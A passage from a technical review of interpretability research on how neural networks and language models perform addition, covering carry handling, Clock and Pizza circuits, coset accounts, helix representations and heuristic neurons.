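| Mistral-7B | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

A model that didn't use the units digits couldn't distinguish these two sets, so its average score across them would be 0.50 however often it predicted a carry. All three models scored well above that, so they do use information from two columns ahead, though unreliably.

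Baeumel and colleagues also trained probes to read the answer's units digit while the model was writing the hundreds digit. The probes were right less than 24% of the time, which they took as a sign that the model doesn't use the units at that point. But the units affect the hundreds digit only through whether they carry, and a probe for the units digit could easily miss that information.

The one-column rule works better as a rough guide to harder sums. With more numbers to add, carries can be larger than 1, and the next column alone determines them less often. The rule's predicted accuracy for the first digit falls to 87.8% with four numbers and 54.0% with eleven. Measured accuracy followed these predictions closely until around eight numbers, then fell below them.

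Llama-3 writes up to three digits per token, so a carry within a three-digit answer doesn't have to cross between tokens. Its 8B version made no errors on the hard three-digit sets. Baeumel and colleagues therefore tested Llama-3 on six-digit numbers. Llama-3-70B wrote the thousands digit correctly in 67% of sums where the hundreds generated a carry, but in only 48% where the carry came from the tens and had to pass through the hundreds.

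Their intervention on Gemma-2-9B gives direct evidence of where a carry comes from. It used neurons that *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group, had linked to the tens digit. The base was 347 + 231 = 578, and the source was 347 + 482 = 829, in which the tens carry. Replacing the tens neurons' activations in the base with those from the source lowered the probability of writing 5 as the first digit by an average of 49.6 percentage points over 200 such pairs, and raised the probability of 6 by 48.8 points.

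So these neurons do pass a carry to the hundreds, but the experiment doesn't show that they depend only on the tens digits. A source such as 347 + 258 = 605 would test this, because its tens digits total 9 and produce a carry only when the carry from the units is added. If swapping in those activations also produced a 6, the neurons would represent the finished carry and not just the tens column's own label.

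Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, found that probes could read the carry at every digit position in Llama-3-8B with nearly 100% accuracy by layer 19. But the full sum became readable at about the same depth, so the probes may have detected by-products of the answer. Yan ran no intervention to check whether the model used the carries.

These are all small or mid-sized open models from 2023 and 2024, and they answered without writing out their working. Their error rates are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

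### A carry that comes in degrees

A model that uses the next column well and the one after it poorly might not be using labels at all. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied Qwen3-4B adding three ten-digit numbers and propose that it estimates a continuous *carry potential*:

Φ = *r*₁/10 + *r*₂/100 + *r*₃/1000 + …

Here *r*₁ is the total of the next column to the right, *r*₂ the total of the one after that, and so on. The correct carry is Φ, the weighted sum discussed earlier, rounded down. Random noise added to Φ represents the model's imprecision. If Φ is 0.99, a little noise can push it past 1, and the model then writes a digit that is one too high.

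Wen and colleagues report that errors clustered where Φ was close to a whole number, and that final-layer activations shifted smoothly as Φ increased. The errors are the better evidence, because by the final layer the output digit is almost settled. A model that gave 3 and 4 similar probabilities would probably have activations between those for 3 and those for 4, whichever method it had used to find the carry.

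A noisy potential would also explain the results on Gemma-2 and Mistral. The units contribute a tenth as much as the tens, so they would influence the carry but not reliably determine it.

The label and potential accounts make opposite predictions about which of some sums are harder. In 248 + 149, the tens total 8 and the units 17. The tens column is a *kill*, so a model using labels doesn't need the units and should rarely get the hundreds digit wrong. But Φ is 0.97, so a model using a noisy potential should often carry into the hundreds by mistake. In 240 + 150, the tens total 9 and the units 0. The tens column is a *propagate*, so a model using labels also needs the units, but Φ is only 0.90, so a model using a noisy potential should make fewer mistakes than on the first sum. Comparing error rates on many such pairs would show which account better fits the model's behaviour, without inspecting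 its internals.

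## Why have several different circuits been proposed for modular addition?

Carries matter only if a network receives numbers as digits. In most studies of modular addition, each number is a single token, so the network begins with no information about which numbers are close together. Training usually leads it to place the numbers around a circle, and *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven earlier studies that found this layout. Researchers agree much less about what the networks do next. The networks differ somewhat, but researchers have also described similar computations in different terms and at different levels of detail.

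### Adding on a circle

Addition modulo *p* can be done on a circle by placing each number *a* at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/*p* and the frequency *k* is a whole number. With *k* = 1, the numbers go around once in order, like the hours on a clock face. With *k* = 2, they go around twice. Turning through the angle for *a* and then the angle for *b* gives the angle for *a* + *b*. Adding *p* makes *k* full turns, so *a* + *b* and its remainder modulo *p* have the same position on the circle.

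A network can store a point on the circle as two coordinates, cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*). The pair of directions in activation space that holds them is a Fourier feature. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, concluded that small transformers use these features as follows:

1. Look up the cosines and sines of *wa* and *wb*.
2. Combine them to get the point for *a* + *b*:

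cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

3. Give every possible answer *c* a score:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

4. Do the same at a few other frequencies, add up the scores, and choose the answer with the highest total.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns. If *p* is prime, this happens only when *c* is the remainder of *a* + *b*. Step 3 is easy for a network because cos(*wc*) and sin(*wc*) are constants, which it can store as weights. Step 2 is harder because it multiplies one input's coordinates by the other's, and a layer of weights can only multiply its inputs by constants.

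Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, with *k* = 1. Neighbouring numbers are 360°/7 ≈ 51.4° apart, so 5 is at 257.1°, with coordinates (−0.22, −0.97), and 4 is at 205.7°, with coordinates (−0.90, −0.43). Step 2 gives:

cosine: (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) ≈ −0.22

sine: (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) ≈ 0.97

This point is at 102.9°, which is the position of 2, the correct answer. The scores are:

| Answer *c* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
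|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | **1.00** | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| *k* = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | **1.00** | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| *k* = 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | **1.00** | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Total | −0.50 | −0.50 | **3.00** | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

With one frequency, the correct answer, 2, scores only 0.38 higher than the runner-up. The other frequencies put different numbers next to 2, so a wrong answer that scores well at one frequency scores badly at another. With all three frequencies, the lead is 3.5.

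Extra frequencies matter more when *p* is larger. Modulo 113, any single frequency gives the correct answer a score of 1 and the runner-up 0.998. Nanda and colleagues' main network used five frequencies, which, if weighted equally, give the correct answer a total of 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) calls this a majority vote among the frequencies. It also reports that frequencies compete within each neuron during training, and that the neuron's random starting values determine which one wins.

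### The evidence for rotation

Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon memorised those pairs, and after about 10,000 passes through the training data it could also add the rest. To find patterns in the weights, they used a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of values as a sum of waves. Of the 56 possible frequencies, only six had substantial weight in the table of number vectors. The later parts of the network used five of those: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

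The weights from the MLP to the answer scores depended almost entirely on ten directions in the MLP's activations, two for each frequency. Nanda and colleagues measured the activations along these directions and found the quantities from step 2, with the predicted cosine or sine of *w*(*a* + *b*) explaining 93–98% of the variation along each. The formula from step 3, summed over the five frequencies, explained 95% of the variation in the answer scores.

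Ablations supported the same account. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. When Nanda and colleagues removed the ten directions from the MLP's output, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that results from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

This is strong evidence about the inputs and outputs of step 2, but weaker evidence about how the network does the multiplication, which is what most of the later disagreement is about.

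Nanda and colleagues also followed the circuit through training by removing the five frequencies from the network's scores and measuring how much this hurt its performance on the training pairs. The damage began to grow after about 1,400 passes, long before accuracy on new pairs rose. This measure gave earlier warning than the circuit scores in the binary increment study, which rose together with test accuracy. But it requires knowing the final frequencies, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers usually derive such measures from the finished network and apply them retrospectively. That review still describes trigonometric identities as the algorithm these networks learn.

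The recurrent network that Rangamani trained on addition modulo 113 also computed the cosine and sine of *w*(*a* + *b*), using six frequencies. Its accuracy stayed above 99% when he removed any one of them, but fell to 28% when he removed four.

### Averaging instead of rotating

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes networks that seemed to start from the same circles but skip the multiplication in step 2. It names Nanda and colleagues' method the Clock and the new one the Pizza.

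The Pizza method takes the point halfway between *a* and *b*. This midpoint is at a distance of |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| from the centre of the circle, in the direction *w*(*a* + *b*)/2 or exactly opposite. All pairs with the same answer therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre. The network has to identify this line, which is like finding the right pair of opposite pizza slices.

Doubling the midpoint's angle gives the angle of the answer. The midpoint can be on either side of the centre, because doubling turns the half-turn difference into a full turn. A network can approximate the doubling with absolute values, since |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*. It can compute each absolute value with two ReLU neurons, because |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*).

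For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the midpoint is (−0.56, −0.70). Subtracting the absolute values of its coordinates gives the new first coordinate, 0.56 − 0.70 = −0.14. The same calculation with the axes turned by 45° gives the second, 0.79. The resulting point is at about 100°, and the nearest number is 2, at 102.9°.

The answer scores at each frequency are approximately:

Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

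The extra factor makes the Pizza method unreliable when *a* and *b* are nearly opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is near the centre. In the example modulo 7, 5 + 4 and 3 + 6 both give 2, but the midpoint of 5 and 4 is 0.90 from the centre, while that of 3 and 6 is only 0.22 away. Other frequencies can compensate by placing the same two numbers closer together.

Zhong and colleagues compared two transformers trained on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary, learned attention, and the other had constant attention, which weights all tokens equally.

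| | Constant attention | Learned attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only the three strongest circles | 91.4% | 100% |

Gradient symmetricity measures whether a small change to the vector for *a* affects the scores the same way as an identical change to the vector for *b*. It should be close to 1 for a network that averages the two vectors. Distance irrelevance measures how much the correct answer's score varies when *a* − *b* is fixed. It should be low if the Pizza factor is present. The last row shows the weakness with opposite pairs, which three additional circles compensated for in the constant-attention network.

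The most direct test was to keep one circle and compare the network's scores with both formulas. For the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation and the Clock formula about 75%.

The architecture explains much of this result. Constant attention adds the two vectors before the MLP receives them, so high gradient symmetricity is almost guaranteed. If the vectors also lie on circles, their sum inevitably shrinks when the numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. Transformers that mix constant and learned attention are more informative. Zhong and colleagues varied the mix and found a fairly sharp boundary between Pizza-like and Clock-like networks. Wider networks needed a larger share of learned attention to become Clock-like. Pizza-like networks still mostly averaged the two vectors, even when they had some learned attention available.

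Many of Zhong and colleagues' networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, passed the test for circles. Some of the rest arranged the numbers along a line, and others traced looping shapes resembling Lissajous curves. Such curves come from plotting waves of different frequencies against each other, so those networks may still have used Fourier features. Zhong and colleagues left them for future work.

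### One midpoint or two methods?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the Clock and Pizza networks learn the same algorithm. Their analysis starts from what a typical first-layer neuron computes before its ReLU:

cos(*wa* + *s*) + cos(*wb* + *t*)

Here *s* and *t* are the neuron's offsets for the two inputs. The sum equals

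2 cos((*w*(*a* − *b*) + *s* − *t*)/2) × cos((*w*(*a* + *b*) + *s* + *t*)/2)

If *s* = *t* in every neuron, the first factor is always cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2). All the neurons at that frequency then respond weakly to opposite pairs, as in the Pizza method. If the offsets differ, each neuron responds weakly to different pairs, so some neurons can respond strongly where others respond weakly.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained 703 networks of each of four types. In transformers with constant attention and in those with learned attention, most neurons had nearly equal offsets. The offsets were spread out only in networks whose first layer received the two number vectors side by side. The team also examined a Clock and a Pizza network published by Zhong and colleagues. In each, two dimensions captured over 99% of the variation in the inputs to a group of neurons with the same frequency, so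 those neurons received little more than the midpoint.

This is good evidence against a pure Clock, but the two types of transformer still differ. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues measured the statistical distance between the two types' distributions. It was 0.03 for the inputs at which neurons responded most strongly, but 0.78 for gradient symmetricity, which they call a "very strong difference". They also found that some neurons in the learned-attention networks responded directly to *a* + *b*, and suggest that attention does a weak form of multiplication.

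The original network's answer scores also suggest a mixture. If a network followed the Pizza formula exactly, the Clock formula would explain 8/π², or about 81%, of the variation in its scores. Nanda and colleagues measured 95%, so something in their network, such as learned attention or neurons with unequal offsets, must have compensated for the Pizza formula's weakness on opposite pairs.

### Reordering five objects

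There is a similar dispute about a harder task. Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them and a way to undo each one. Another group is S₅, the 120 ways of reordering five objects. Combining two reorderings means applying one after the other, and the result usually depends on which comes first.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that networks handle any group with a generalised version of the Clock. The network assigns each element a matrix, so that multiplying two elements' matrices gives the matrix for their combination. It multiplies the matrices for *a* and *b*, then multiplies the result by the inverse of the matrix for each possible answer *c*. The score for *c* is the sum of the final matrix's diagonal entries, which is highest for the right answer. In modular addition, the matrices are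 rotations and the score is 2 cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is the Clock formula.

Chughtai and colleagues found that two sets of matrices, one of single numbers (1 or −1) and one of 4 × 4 matrices, accounted for 85% of the variation in the scores of their main S₅ network. They recovered the matrices for the combined element almost exactly from the activations. Removing the 4 × 4 part raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55. They found similar results in networks trained on seven groups, although different random starting points often led to different sets of matrices.

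Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same setup for S₅ and for S₆, the reorderings of six objects, and found no evidence that the networks multiplied these larger matrices. In their account, neurons respond to simpler facts, such as whether the combined reordering moves object 1 to position 5. The reorderings that do so form a coset, which is the set you get by combining every element of a subgroup (a smaller group inside the full one) with one fixed element.

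A pair of neurons can check this fact without multiplying anything. The first reordering moves object 1 to some position, and the second moves the object in some position to position 5. Object 1 ends up in position 5 only if those two positions are the same. The neurons represent the five possible positions as 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 for the first reordering and as −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 for the second, then add the two numbers. The total is 0 only when the positions match. One neuron responds to positive totals and the other to negative ones, so both output 0 exactly when object 1 reaches position 5. Twenty-five facts of this kind, one for each pairing of object and position, identify the combined reordering.

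Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on S₆. Knowing the coset helped predict the input to more than 99% of the neurons, and most of these neurons had almost exactly one input value per coset. Removing the neurons that didn't fit left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S₅ networks.

They also reversed the sign of one input's contribution, which reduced the networks' accuracy to 0%. Reversing the sign of both contributions left accuracy at 100%. A network that multiplies matrices would give the same results, because two minus signs cancel.

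In another test, they replaced ReLU with the absolute value, and the loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. The matrix account arguably predicts this, though they say it does not. ReLU(*x*) equals *x*/2 + |*x*|/2. The *x*/2 part is only the sum of a term that depends on *a* and a term that depends on *b*, and Chughtai and colleagues had found that removing such terms made no difference. Switching to the absolute value removes those terms and doubles the rest under either account. Doubling the scores would turn a loss of about 10⁻⁶ into one of about 10⁻¹² or less.

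The best evidence for cosets is therefore that neurons take so few distinct values, which the matrix account does not predict. Cosets can also explain how Chughtai and colleagues recovered their matrices. The 25 facts about objects and positions can be written as a 5 × 5 grid of 0s and 1s, which is itself a matrix for the reordering. Removing a constant part and changing coordinates turns this grid into one of the 4 × 4 matrices. Anyone who looks for those matrices in a network that stores these facts will therefore find them, even if the network never multiplies matrices.

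Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, tried to unify the matrix and coset accounts with what they call a ρ-set circuit, and wrote compact proofs about trained networks. A ρ-set is a collection of vectors that the matrices only rearrange among themselves. For S₅, one example is five arrows, one for each object being reordered. The reorderings that move one given arrow to another form a coset, so matrices and cosets describe the same structure.

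### Approximate remainders

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, propose a single account of the Clock, the Pizza and the coset circuits. They started from the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets a residue number system identify a number by its remainders. They expected a network adding modulo a composite number, such as 66, to work with the remainders after division by that number's factors, in this case 6 and 11.

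In addition modulo 66, the frequency-11 wave cos(2π × 11*a*/66) repeats every six numbers, so it depends only on the remainder when *a* is divided by 6. The wave has the same value at 0, 6, 12 and so on up to 60, which together form a coset. The frequency-6 wave depends only on the remainder when *a* is divided by 11. A network using just these two frequencies would be a residue adder.

The trained networks didn't fit this hypothesis. They often learned only one frequency that produced exact cosets, alongside others that didn't. McCracken and colleagues found no meaningful difference between the neurons for the two kinds of frequency, so they loosened the definition.

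Modulo 67, which is prime, frequency 11 gives no two numbers the same value. But numbers that differ by 6 are still close together on the circle, because 6 × 11 = 66 is one short of a full turn. The set {55, 61, 0, 6, 12} consists of five neighbours, and the wave cos(2π × 11*a*/67) is at least 0.98 for all of them. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. In general, an approximate coset around *c* is

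{*c* − *k*₁*d*, …, *c* − *d*, *c*, *c* + *d*, …, *c* + *k*₂*d*}

Adding the step *d* to a number gives the next number around the circle. When the frequency and the modulus have no common factor, *d* is the number that leaves remainder 1 when multiplied by the frequency and divided by the modulus. In the example, *d* is 61, or −6 modulo 67.

Their approximate Chinese remainder algorithm picks a few frequencies, and at each one, neurons respond to approximate cosets that contain the answer. Adding up the evidence singles out the number that belongs to all of them. McCracken and colleagues prove that if *m* frequencies are chosen at random, the correct answer beats every other by more than δ*m* with probability at least ρ, provided that

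*m* > (2 ln *n* − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For a modulus of *n* = 113, six frequencies are enough for a 90% chance of a lead greater than 0.6. Making *n* ten times larger requires only about two more frequencies.

In experiments with clocks, pizzas and ordinary feedforward networks, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of *n*, for both prime and composite moduli. McCracken and colleagues also fitted waves to the neurons in networks with one to four layers. Across a wide range of training settings, they could replace the neurons with the fitted waves and keep 100% accuracy. In the first layer, a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b* was enough, but in the later layers of transformers they often had to add a wave in *a* + *b*.

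Feedforward networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable number vectors did not follow the logarithmic pattern. They learned every possible frequency, about *n*/2 in total. Adding layers or trainable vectors reduced the number to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why.

### A discovery or a coarser description?

The unification mostly works by describing the circuits more coarsely. The algorithm specifies that neurons respond to approximate cosets, but not how the network combines *a* and *b* to produce those responses, which is how the Clock and the Pizza differ. McCracken and colleagues make the same point, comparing their account to a search procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures.

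The definition of an approximate coset is also very permissive. When the modulus is prime, an approximate coset is an arc of the circle, with no useful limit on its length. A cosine is positive over half the circle, so almost any neuron that computes a wave followed by a ReLU will respond to an approximate coset. Once we know that the neurons compute waves, finding approximate cosets tells us little more.

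Some of the results are discoveries about the networks, since neither the logarithmic growth in the number of frequencies nor the simple form of the first-layer neurons was guaranteed. The most specific evidence for the remainder account comes from networks trained modulo 66, which learned frequencies that produce exact cosets more often than other frequencies. The rotation account doesn't obviously explain this, because a frequency that puts eleven numbers at the same point can't distinguish them. But such frequencies may simply be easier to learn, since McCracken and colleagues note that they sometimes need fewer neurons.

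None of these networks computes the same intermediate quantities as a residue number system, so none matches one in the strict sense. Nanda and colleagues' network could not have, because its modulus, 113, is prime and has no smaller factors to take remainders by. It computes positions on circles, and several of these together identify a number, much as several remainders would.

The claim that the account covers other groups is less well tested. For reorderings, McCracken and colleagues rely on Stander and colleagues' results and ran no experiments of their own. In *Interpreting deep neural networks trained on elementary p groups reveals algorithmic structure*, McCracken, Hilgert and colleagues (2026) extend the account to lists of numbers added position by position modulo the same prime, and report a multidimensional version of the Chinese remainder theorem. These groups are a fairly easy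 test because they are several copies of modular addition side by side. A harder test would use a group in which the order of combining elements matters and whose cosets nobody has yet looked for in a network.

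## Do language models add by an algorithm or by many rules of thumb?

Large language models learn to add as a by-product of predicting text, some of which contains sums, and researchers disagree about what kind of procedure results. Some find that the models represent numbers as points on circles, as networks trained on modular addition do, and conclude that they add by combining the circles in a fixed series of steps. Others find thousands of neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, such as an answer between 150 and 180. In their view, the model has no overall procedure and produces the right answer because that answer gets the most support from these neurons.

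The main studies on both sides used sums in which each number, including the answer, is a single token, so the model never has to carry a digit from one token to another.

### Slow waves for size, fast waves for the last digit

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2-XL, a 48-layer language model, in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*. They trained it further on sums of numbers up to 260, after which it got 99.74% of new sums right. They then converted the output of each attention block and MLP into scores for every possible answer, and split those scores into waves.

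For 15 + 93, the MLP in layer 33 raised the scores of all even numbers, while many other MLPs raised the scores of numbers close to 108. The same division appeared across the whole test set. The strongest fast waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, so they repeat every ten numbers and can identify only the last digit. Slow waves, with periods of up to 520, gave the rough size of the answer.

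Zhou and colleagues filtered out each kind of wave and measured accuracy again:

| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The model's answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 without slow waves from the MLPs, and by less than 6 without fast waves from attention. These error sizes are almost inevitable, since scores that repeat every ten numbers are the same for 108 and 118. It is more informative that the MLPs supply nearly all the information about size, while attention supplies more of the information about the last digit.

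The fast waves come from pretraining, the model's original training on general text. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on sums alone, starting from random weights, it had no strong fast waves, reached only 94.4% accuracy and was often off by one. The smaller GPT-2-small reached 54% when trained this way. It reached 100% in all five runs when they gave it a pretrained model's number vectors and trained everything else from scratch.

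Zhou and colleagues also examined the mistakes of larger models they had not fine-tuned. All of GPT-4's wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10, as were 93% of those from GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. The researchers interpret this as a sign of Fourier features, but schoolbook addition also gives an answer off by exactly 10 when the carry from the units is dropped.

### Numbers on a helix

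Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, make a more specific claim. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B without any further training, on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right. According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, the residual stream at a number's token follows the formula

helix(*a*) = *C* *B*(*a*)ᵀ

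where *B*(*a*) is a list containing *a* itself and, for each period *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100, the pair

cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*)

*C* is a matrix, fitted to the model's activations, that maps these nine values to a vector in the residual stream. With a single period, the numbers would lie on a helix, going around a circle while moving steadily along a line. Here there are four periods, so the representation combines four circles with one line.

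To add two numbers, the model would add their angles on each circle, as in the rotation method for modular addition. For 36 + 59:

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Total | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360° = 0° | Multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540° = 180° | Ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Ends in 95 |

Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on the circle in the last row, so, as in modular addition, the model needs the faster circles to tell them apart reliably. With perfect precision, the last row alone would be enough to find both digits. All four periods divide 100, so 95 and 195 have the same position on every circle, and only the line separates them.

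Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the formula by patching. They ran GPT-J on a sum with a different first number, replaced the activations at that number's token with the helix for the original number, and measured how much the score of the original answer rose. At the best layer, the average increases were:

| Replacement | Increase in score |
|---|---|
| Actual activations | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
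| Circles without the line | 6.83 |
| Nine main directions of variation | 6.13 |
| Polynomial in *a* | 3.09 |

The helix recovered about 86% of the effect of the real activations. This was more than the nine directions in which the activations vary most recovered, which have as many dimensions as the helix but no prescribed shape. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no effect, so the formula isn't so flexible that it would fit any data. A helix fitted to 80% of the numbers also worked on the other 20%.

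Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the computation through GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14, copy the two helices to the final token. The MLPs in layers 14–18 produce a helix for *a* + *b*, and those in layers 19–27 turn it into answer scores. About 1% of GPT-J's MLP neurons were enough to get 80% of the sums right. When they replaced those neurons' inputs with fitted waves in *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*, the model kept roughly 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs.

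Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs in layers 14–18 multiply cosines and sines, as the rotation method requires, but they couldn't isolate this calculation. This is a bigger problem than the missing quarter, because their evidence shows only that helices for *a* and *b* go in and a helix for *a* + *b* comes out. In small networks, several different circuits can do that. The helix for the answer also had a weaker effect in Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models, and they think the model may use additional methods. For some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, the helix did worse than the nine main directions even in GPT-J.

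Their analysis of GPT-J's mistakes is good evidence against a schoolbook adder. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. If dropped carries had caused the answers that were 10 too low, the units digits in those sums would all have totalled 10 or more. But such totals were not significantly more common among these mistakes than among the others.

### Thousands of rules of thumb

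Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, focused on Llama3-8B but also studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. They used numbers from 0 to 300 and all four basic operations. For addition, six attention heads were enough to bring the necessary information to the final token, and the MLPs did the rest of the computation. In the second half of the model, 200 neurons per layer (about 1.5%), or 3,200 in total for each operation, were enough to preserve most of the performance.

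They plotted each neuron's activation for every pair of numbers and saw that most neurons seemed to follow a simple rule. They describe five kinds:

| Rule | When the neuron is active |
|---|---|
| Range | One of the numbers, or the answer, is in a certain range, such as 150 to 180 |
| Remainder | One of the numbers, or the answer, leaves a certain remainder, such as 2 when divided by 5 |
| Digit pattern | One of the numbers, or the answer, has certain digits, such as a 6 in the tens place |
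| Equal numbers | The two numbers are the same |
| Several answers | The answer is one of two to four particular values (division only) |

A program then matched neurons to rules. For a rule that fitted 9,000 of the possible sums, for example, the program took the 9,000 sums on which a neuron was most active and assigned the rule to that neuron if at least 60% of them fitted it. For rules about the answer, it also considered how strongly the neuron raised the score of the correct answer. A neuron could match several rules, and 91% of neurons matched at least one.

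The 60% threshold is harder to reach by chance for some rules than for others. The first number is even in about half of all sums, so a neuron with no preference would reach about 50% on that rule. Only a tenth of answers end in 5, so 60% on that rule is strong evidence of a real preference.

Nikankin and colleagues tested the rules with two kinds of ablation. In the first, they removed all the neurons that matched one rule. Accuracy on sums that fitted the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%, and fell less on other sums. In the second, they chose a sum and removed neurons from all the rules that applied to it. This reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 applicable neurons per layer left almost no correct answers, both in the finished model and at every earlier stage of training they examined.

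They conclude that the model uses a "bag of heuristics" rather than an algorithm or memorised answers. Each neuron adds a little to the scores of the answers that fit its rule, and the correct answer fits the most rules. They think Fourier features are only part of this mechanism.

The ablations are good evidence that these neurons help the model output the answer, but weaker evidence about how it computes the answer. Many of the neurons were selected partly because they raise the correct answer's score, so removing them would reduce accuracy whatever process had activated them.

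Nikankin and colleagues also asked why the model makes mistakes. On average, the sums it got wrong had more applicable neurons than the sums it got right, although the researchers had expected fewer. Together, those neurons pushed slightly less strongly towards the correct answer.

### Tracing 36 + 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They used a method from *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, that approximates the model's MLPs with a network that is easier to interpret. That network has 30 million features, most of them inactive on any given input, and researchers can trace which features influence which others.

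Researchers found that a language model uses two paths to add 36 and 59. One estimates the size of the answer. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for adding such numbers, which activates one for answers near 92. The other finds the last digit. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates a feature for answers that end in 5. Together, the two paths give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

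This method needs no carry, but its estimate of the size must be within 5 of the right answer. An estimate of 89 would lead to 85, an error of exactly 10. Many of GPT-J's mistakes look like this.

The 6 + 9 feature was also active on text that contains no written sum. In one example, the model was completing a citation for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995, which the model predicted. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the 6 + 9 feature with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is direct evidence that the feature affects only the last digit.

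Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had worked out 36 + 59. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is how a ripple-carry adder works. But when they traced how the model had produced 95 in this conversation, they found the same features as before. They suggest that the model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learns to do them through a separate process. A model's description of its method is therefore poor evidence about its circuit.

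The tracing describes the approximating network, which doesn't reproduce the original exactly, and Lindsey and colleagues say it gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their full account of the two paths covers a single sum, although they also plotted individual features across all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100.

### Symbols, words and code

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether models learn separate rules for each way of writing a sum. They gave three Llama-3 models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code, identified the most important neurons for each form, and kept those common to all three. Removing these shared neurons quickly ruined performance, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

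Llama-3-8B answered some sums correctly in one form but not in another. Naganna and colleagues copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one, which corrected more than 97% of the addition failures. They conclude that both runs use the same circuit and that the failed run puts it in the wrong state. But they copied activations from layer 16 onwards, and a probe could already read most answers by layer 19, so much of what they copied may have been the finished answer. The result shows that the neurons represent answers in much the same way for all three forms, but the model might still calculate those answers differently.

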